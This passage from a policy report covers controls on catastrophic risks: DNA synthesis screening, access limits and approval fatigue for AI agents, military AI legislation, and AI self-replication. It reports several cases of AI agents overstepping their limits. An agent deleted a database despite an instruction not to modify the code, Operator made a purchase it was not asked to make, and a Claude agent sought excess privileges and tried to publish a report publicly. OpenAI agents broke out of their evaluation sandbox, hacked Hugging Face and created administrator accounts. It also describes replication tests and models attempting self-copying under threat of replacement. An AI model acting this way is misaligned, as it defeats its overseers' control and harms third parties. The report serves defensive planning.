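| US national policy | Issued; phasing in | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Loss of funding; up to five years' exclusion |
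| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Proposed | Private suppliers as well | Not yet settled |
| UK screening guidance (2024) | Voluntary | Nobody | None |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | Audits by member states; fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue |

*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that suppliers in more than 50 countries have also long had to screen orders to comply with export controls. But these controls penalise a supplier only for shipping dangerous material abroad without a licence, so they don't cover sales within a country.

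Under the US policy, approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send test orders. The earlier US framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

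The largest gap is privately funded research. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. An open letter in June 2026 asked Congress to make screening mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among its signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers. A supplier that already screens would benefit from a law that made its cheaper rivals do the same.

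A university buyer will be able to check compliance fairly easily. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the US health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers. The buyer should check the list at each purchase and keep a dated copy. If buying through a reseller, the buyer should also ask who screens the order. The public list conflicts with Sentinel Bio's wish for secrecy, because a malicious buyer could use it to work out which suppliers have not been approved. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this conflict.

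An inspector should start from the deliveries and look for each one's screening record, since a log of screened orders omits any that skipped the check. The inspector should also read a sample of the reviewers' reasons for releasing flagged orders, confirm that the reports reached the authorities, and place test orders without warning. To test a benchtop machine, the inspector can disconnect it from the network and see whether it still prints. After an outbreak, investigators could also use the records to find out who had ordered related sequences.

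### Costs, delays and other countries

Screening costs less than it used to. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that keeps customers' sequences private and also works on benchtop machines. The software's developers argue that governments no longer need to avoid regulation for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage. Human review and customer checks still cost money, which large suppliers can afford more easily than small ones.

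A flagged order can hold up an experiment, and researchers who study dangerous pathogens will be flagged most often. Approving a laboratory in advance for particular sequences would spare it repeated reviews but make its account more valuable to a thief. Under the US policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so cautious administrators may add their own checks. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes the policy, expects a huge amount of extra work for biosafety officers, as 王 reports. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, with no guarantee of funding. If its verification comes late, research purchases will stall or the government will have to accept unverified suppliers.

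American rules can have some effect abroad because the United States buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think making screening a condition of selling in the United States could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, since foreign suppliers would comply to reach American buyers. The current policy will cover fewer orders because it applies only to federally funded buyers. China has no national screening rules, although its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke say they follow the industry's standard. American pressure has the least effect on small suppliers that sell only to local customers.

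### Chemicals, nuclear material and code

Governments have controlled other dangerous materials for much longer. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states make in large, expensive plants, and international inspectors measure declared stocks. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Chemicals are harder to control because many ingredients of weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes, by July 2023. Yet international investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined. In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin it had made itself. Such attacks are rare partly because of material controls, but also because of deterrence and the difficulty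 of making the weapons.

Biological material is harder to account for than plutonium. An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice if a kilogram is missing, but a tiny sample of a virus can be grown into a large one. Controls on DNA therefore have to work before the first delivery, much as security for model weights has to work before the first copy leaves the developer's control.

A cyberattack needs no comparable material, only a computer, an internet connection and code, which a model can write. Computing power comes closest to being a scarce input, but in AISI's tests a long attack attempt with a cheap open-weight model cost little more than a dollar. Hosting companies can close an attacker's account, but they sell the same service to millions of ordinary customers and usually can't tell what the attacker is doing until the attack has begun. Preventing damage depends much more on the target's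 owner, who can repair flaws and restrict what any program, including an AI agent, can access.

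## Limiting what AI agents can reach and do

An organisation that uses AI agents decides what they can reach. An agent acts through software tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a program that sends commands to a machine, and it can do little damage through a tool it doesn't have. Limits on tools, like DNA screening, work no matter which model is used, so they are most useful when someone has misjudged the model.

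*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), describes two failures that such limits could have prevented. One agent deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when a user had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible steps such as purchases. Neither incident did much harm, and the playbook doesn't count either as loss of control. But an agent without permission to delete the database or charge the user's card could not have made these mistakes, whatever its training.

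Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's deployment context (what job it does and where), its affordances (what it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do there). For example, an agent that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets. An agent with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. An organisation can change an agent's access today, even though researchers don't yet agree on which abilities lead to loss of control, or how advanced those abilities must be.

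### Setting an agent's limits

A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices should first list the actions that would be large or hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier, changing a supplier's bank details, or making any payment above $5,000. The list should also include creating accounts and passwords because, as Stix and colleagues point out, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can give itself more resources or privileges.

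Each agent needs its own account. If an agent borrows an employee's login, the records won't show which of them made a payment, and the company can't shut the agent out without shutting out the employee too. The same problems arise when agents share an account. If an agent starts helper agents, they should get no more access than it has.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its task requires. For example, an invoice agent can read invoices and prepare payments, but it can't open the payroll system. Agents sometimes try to take more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked it. Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may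 persuade poorly informed users to widen their access, which is a good reason to have someone other than the daily user decide what an agent can access.

Spending caps have to cover total spending as well as single payments. An agent that may pay up to $200 without approval can spend $200,000 in a day by making 1,000 payments. A company with 50 agents that may each spend $1,000 a day could lose $50,000 a day. If it took eight days to notice, which is how long the relevant alert took in the Hugging Face break-in, it could lose $400,000. The bank or payment service should enforce the cap, because an agent might be able to change a cap set in its own software. Access should also expire when the task is due to end.

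Finally, the company needs a way to revoke access mid-task, through a system that the agent cannot alter. Disabling the account may not be enough, because access tokens issued earlier can keep working until they expire and queued payments may still go out. The company can test this by cutting off an agent during a harmless task and timing how long it takes for the last action to stop. Revoking access won't stop an agent that has copied itself to computers outside the company's control.

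### When approval becomes a habit

Human approval fails if people have to approve too much, even though it looks like the safest of these limits. Reviewing a thousand requests a day at 30 seconds each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer with only two hours has about seven seconds for each request. Nearly all requests are harmless, so approving them without reading seldom has visible consequences.

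Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

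Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still let more than half of the dangerous commands through.

Having people approve every command as well would have helped very little. Testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

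If only 20 requests a day need approval, a reviewer can spend 25 minutes on each in the same 8 hours and 20 minutes. That leaves time to look for evidence that didn't come from the agent, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people do examine decisions that come less often and are easier to understand, though they may also reject plans as a matter of taste. An organisation can check its reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that they should refuse.

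### Payments, power grids, laboratories and weapons

The table applies the same steps to four settings. The entries are illustrations, and a real organisation would need more detailed ones.

| Setting | Agent may do alone | A person must approve | Limit on the total | What a safe stop requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Pay known suppliers small amounts | New suppliers, changed bank details, large sums | Daily spending by all agents together | Cancelling queued payments |
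| Power grid | Read measurements, forecast demand | Switching lines or power stations | Power switched per minute | Staff who can run the grid by hand |
| Laboratory | Run approved procedures | New organisms, DNA orders, changes to containment | Quantities and number of runs | Leaving equipment and samples in a safe state |
| Weapons | Sort intelligence, suggest options | Any use of lethal force | Area, duration and number of targets | A way to abort that survives lost communications |

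Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe damage and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Power grids fit this description. A grid operator can send measurements to the agent through a one-way link, which physically prevents commands from travelling back. Some protective actions have to happen within a fraction of a second, too fast for human approval, so the operator should leave them to conventional equipment whose settings the agent can't change.

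Small actions can add up on a grid as they do in payments. Switching off one 3-kilowatt water heater is harmless, but an agent that controls 100,000 of them could remove 300 megawatts of demand at once, about the output of a medium-sized power station. The limit therefore has to apply to all the devices together. Stix and colleagues also cite a scenario in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure and recovery is slow. Manual controls should therefore not depend on the accounts or network that the agent uses.

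An AI agent that designs laboratory experiments should not be able to approve its own DNA orders. The supplier's screening then provides a second check. Stopping an agent suddenly can be dangerous if it controls the cooling for a reaction or the ventilation that contains a pathogen, so the laboratory should keep those systems outside the agent's control.

### Nuclear command

Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses of AI agents, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards. The American and Chinese governments have publicly accepted part of this. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White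 House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The official Chinese summary included the same point, Dawn reported.

Donald Trump and Xi have since gone further, at least in words. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower agreement about major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent's version is broader and would cover every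 drone that uses AI to select a target.

A provision in the US defence act for 2025 (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons. The provision also covers the validation of messages from commanders. It sets no tests or penalties.

None of these commitments keeps AI out of the information that reaches a leader. A president with only a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning might approve the recommended action without checking it, much as a tired programmer approves a command. To make the human decision meaningful, the military would need to confirm the warning through a separate source and tell the president which parts of the assessment came from AI.

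### What the AI Guardrails Act would require

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, and it has not become law. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI in three ways:

- to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis
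- to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"

The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Slotkin's office, says the armed forces should adopt AI quickly. It also says that the decision to launch nuclear weapons should remain solely with the president and that humans must stay accountable for lethal force.

Only the ban on autonomous weapons allows a waiver. The Secretary of Defense could personally waive the ban for one system for up to a year at a time, citing extraordinary national security circumstances. The Secretary would also have to certify that the system was no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job. Congress would have to receive notice within five days, and the notice would have to include test results, the area of use and procedures for switching the system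 off.

Matching human error rates is a limited safeguard because it doesn't cap the total number of mistakes. If human operators made mistakes in 1% of engagements, a system with the same rate would pass, but it would make 50 times as many mistakes if it fought 50 times as often. It is also hard to show that a system meets the standard. By the rule of 3 explained earlier, it would take about 300 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

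The nuclear ban allows no exceptions, but it covers only executing a launch, so AI could still recommend a launch or help choose targets. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes a stricter bill that would also prohibit AI in nuclear target selection.

The rule on lethal force borrows its central phrase from an existing Pentagon directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The bill's main contributions here would be to stop a future Secretary from simply rewriting the directive and to let Congress see each exception.

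The Senate Armed Services Committee put more specific rules into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep records of how systems selected targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting. It assigns realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Congress has not yet enacted the bill.

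A bipartisan House bill addresses approval by habit more directly. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence. This would give the person approving a strike something to compare with the AI's answer. However, the bill accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and an officer who only watches a screen might count as oversight.

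### The pressure to widen access

Limits make agents less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to gradually weaken those limits. They argue that society will eventually give highly capable systems enough access to cause loss of control, and that most paths from there lead to disaster. They base this on a theoretical map of possible futures that assigns no probabilities, so the number of bad paths is weak evidence of how likely those paths are.

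The evidence is better that users feel pressure to stop approving each action. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer explains, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." The engineer still reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

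Supporters of limits can reply that good limits allow more delegation. A company that knows its agent can lose at most $1,000 a day can leave it working overnight, which it couldn't do if someone had to approve every payment. Anthropic says business users of its automated check produce about 25% more code changes, though teams already keen on agents may have adopted it first. Another option is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's tools can't damage anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

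The reply is only partly convincing. In the experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands and the human testers missed 910, almost eight times as many. If a company switched to the automated check and let its agents do eight times as much work, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. That may be acceptable when a spending cap limits each loss, but not when a single command could black out a city. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

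Companies can also train models to respect limits, but a trained agent may still look for a way around an obstacle. When one of Anthropic's agents couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website, but an automated check stopped it.

Training therefore can't replace limits on access, as Operator's unrequested purchase also showed. An organisation that wants to give an agent more freedom can add one permission at a time, each expiring after a fixed period unless someone reads the agent's records and justifies renewing it.

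## Stopping AI systems that copy themselves

In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help. If an AI agent has installed copies of itself on other people's computers, someone has to find and remove every copy, because revoking the agent's permissions is not enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once such copies have spread, no single party can enforce a shutdown everywhere.

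### What a copy needs

To copy itself, an AI system has to obtain its weights, get computing power, pay for it, install a working copy and avoid removal. Different organisations can block each step.

| Requirement | Who can deny it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by preventing theft | Anyone can download an open-weight model |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and other owners of AI chips | Stolen accounts and hacked machines |
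| Payment | Banks, payment firms and cloud billing departments | Hacked machines cost the agent nothing |
| A working installation | Cloud companies and network operators that notice large transfers or unexpected AI workloads | Small models transfer in minutes |
| Avoiding removal | Everyone who runs an affected machine | A single missed copy can start again |

An agent could also copy only its software and instructions and keep using the developer's service to run the model. The developer could stop all such copies by closing their accounts, but this wouldn't stop copies that carry the weights, because they don't depend on the developer.

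Renting computers leaves a trail of payments, and somebody has to earn or steal the money for them. If a copy of an AI system needs two H100 chips and a cloud company charges $3 an hour for each, running one copy costs $144 a day and running a thousand costs $144,000 a day.

A cloud company can cap new customers' spending until its staff have spoken to a person who is legally responsible for the account. With a $500 cap, the copy above would run for about three and a half days. Checking whether software operates the account is less useful, because honest customers also let agents manage their servers. Providers and payment firms should also look for accounts that share a card, a contact address or identical files, and freeze them together.

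These checks fail if the agent uses a real customer's stolen login or runs on hacked machines. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a prototype that runs on hacked machines, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The program breaks into computers and uses their chips to run open-weight models, which work out how to infect more machines.

### How well models replicate in tests

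RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests these abilities one at a time. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing copies, and keeping them running. They include simplified versions of real tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

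High scores on separate tasks can overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole process. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four steps completes all four only 13% of the time (0.6^4), if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. Retrying improves its chances, but each failure may alert a defender.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Palisade Research told agents to break into a server with a planted flaw, install a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT agents can't access their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead.

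| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

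The last column is more relevant for a closed model, because its refusals offer some protection. For an open-weight model the middle column is more relevant, because anyone can train the refusals away. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 only nine months apart. It has since released models that are much better at hacking, so even 81% may understate what current models can do on this test.

In another trial, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and did not intervene after that. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. But the researchers had supplied the machines, chosen the order of the targets and given each one a flaw that was easy to exploit.

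Nobody in these trials tried to remove the copies, so the trials don't show whether copies would survive such efforts. Copies multiply only if each makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. In the trial that began in Canada, each step took about 54 minutes on average. If one attempt in three succeeds and failures take equally long, a copy needs about 2.7 hours to make one new copy. If defenders removed copies faster than that, the number of copies would fall. On the real internet, finding a poorly protected machine with a suitable chip would take much longer. If each attempt took a month, at the same success rate, defenders would have about three months.

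*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring survival, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the agent's services. An agent would still find this much easier to survive than a security team that searches for copies and changes its methods when one escapes.

The Palisade experiment also doesn't show whether models would copy themselves without being told to. By 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models did try, for example after researchers told them they would be replaced. Those settings were artificial, but the results suggest that pressure to finish a task or keep running can be enough to make a model try.

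Developers have given replication less weight in their safety frameworks. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. The companies may reasonably expect their other thresholds to catch the same models, but they should still test each new model for replication, because success rates can change a lot in nine months.

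### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but neither company's account of the intrusion describes a model copying itself. The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's systems to fetch commands and send back results. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions "self-migrating command-and-control", but this refers to the channel for those commands.

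OpenAI's technical report says that in May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Some then exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an evaluation in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.

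The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found, then resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board and were reaching the internet again.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents used login credentials they found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

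Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using AI to sort its security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in on 20 July, a day after an alert about activity on its internal systems. It blocked the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint.

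Leftover files can also let agents regain access without copying themselves. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to make themselves administrators again.

OpenAI has since barred high-risk research workloads from direct internet access, and it runs them in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also developing tools to stop all evaluations of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if staff don't answer an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made that judgement after it knew what to look for.

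*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the Hugging Face hack the first real-world loss of control. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagrees that the agent had "gone rogue", because it was cheating at a task that people had given it. The distinction matters for explaining the agent's behaviour, but Hugging Face had to repair the same damage in either case.

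### Would copies be easy to find or too weak to matter?

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less concerned about runaway copies than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. Sceptics can also point out that a powerful model needs expensive chips and large file transfers, which somebody should notice, while a model small enough to hide may be too weak to do much.

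This argument is fairly strong for the largest models. A terabyte of weights takes over two hours to cross a one-gigabit connection. The copy would then occupy several valuable chips, and their owner would probably notice when other jobs slowed down. The agents at OpenAI were also conspicuous, since they crashed a server.

Smaller models are harder to spot. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes, which the same connection can transfer in just over seven minutes. In the Palisade test, it ran on a single chip and succeeded more often than the larger, older-generation Qwen3.5-122B. Small models are improving, so a copy that is too weak today may have a more capable successor within months.

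The sceptics also assume that someone will act on the signs. OpenAI had a warning on 27 June but let the evaluation continue. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008 and used no AI, survived for years on neglected machines.

Criminals can give an AI agent money, accounts and instructions to spread, so replication can be dangerous even if the agent has no wish to survive. For now, copies seem unlikely to outlast a determined worldwide effort to remove them. An expensive outbreak on badly maintained machines with AI chips seems much more plausible.

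### Responding to an outbreak

Responders should work in roughly this order, though some steps will overlap:

1. Detect the copies. Signs include AI chips running unknown jobs, large unexplained transfers and new administrator accounts. On-call staff need written authority to stop a suspicious run.
2. Identify the hosts. Cloud companies can search for the same files, credentials and network addresses on other machines. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations partly because both had found the same stolen credentials.
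3. Suspend the accounts. This includes cloud, payment and administrator accounts, as well as any keys that could create new ones.
4. Isolate the networks. Responders should cut off known hosts at the same time where possible, so that one copy can't reinstall another.
5. Preserve evidence. They should save logs and disk images before rebuilding any machines, since these may reveal hosts that nobody has found yet.
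6. Warn others. Other potential victims need the warning signs, and software makers need details of the flaws. A warning should go out earlier if the copies are spreading quickly.

Responders have to choose between acting on the first copy they find and waiting until they have found more. Waiting gives the copies time to spread, but acting early may leave hidden ones running. If a search has a 95% chance of finding each copy independently, it has an 86% chance of finding all of them when there are three (0.95^3), but only a 0.6% chance when there are 100. Responders should therefore expect to search repeatedly and keep watching after the last known copy is gone.

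When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Emergency planners should arrange access to a suitable model in advance, either by running one themselves or by joining a developer's vetted-access programme.

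They also need to decide beforehand who will coordinate companies and governments. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found they first needed to know who was responsible. In July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed a real attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. A government that mistook such an attack for a rival's work might retaliate against the wrong country.

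### Proposed laws

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), NIST would write standards to help organisations list the AI agents on their networks, verify who built and operates them, monitor them and revoke their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary.

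A list of authorised agents would make an unauthorised one easier to spot. The bill would help less on the neglected machines where copies are most likely to survive, because their owners may not follow voluntary standards. It also wouldn't give anyone the power to remove a copy from another organisation's computer.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the government order a shutdown in an emergency, according to the office of Rep. Lieu, one of its sponsors. Ignoring such an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Semafor points out that a model might copy itself across the internet before anyone uses the switch. The bill would therefore be most useful before a model escapes, or while its copies still depend on the developer's service.

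### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three ways the United States could respond quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened humanity or the US government. It finds none of them reliable.

The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can predict the damage without trying the method. The pulses could also cripple the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

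Shutting down the internet would stop fewer essential services at once, but it would still disrupt finance, public safety and industry. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as private links, satellites and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though a capable AI might find other routes. The shutdown would only contain the copies, so people would still have to find and delete them without the internet to coordinate.

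The third option is to release specialised AI programs that spread from machine to machine and either use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or delete its copies. These programs are speculative and could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus on preventing one. He left local measures out of the study, but notes that cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be better when authorities can identify the targets. To do that, they would need to know where large groups of AI chips are and whom to call at each site, even when the internet is down.
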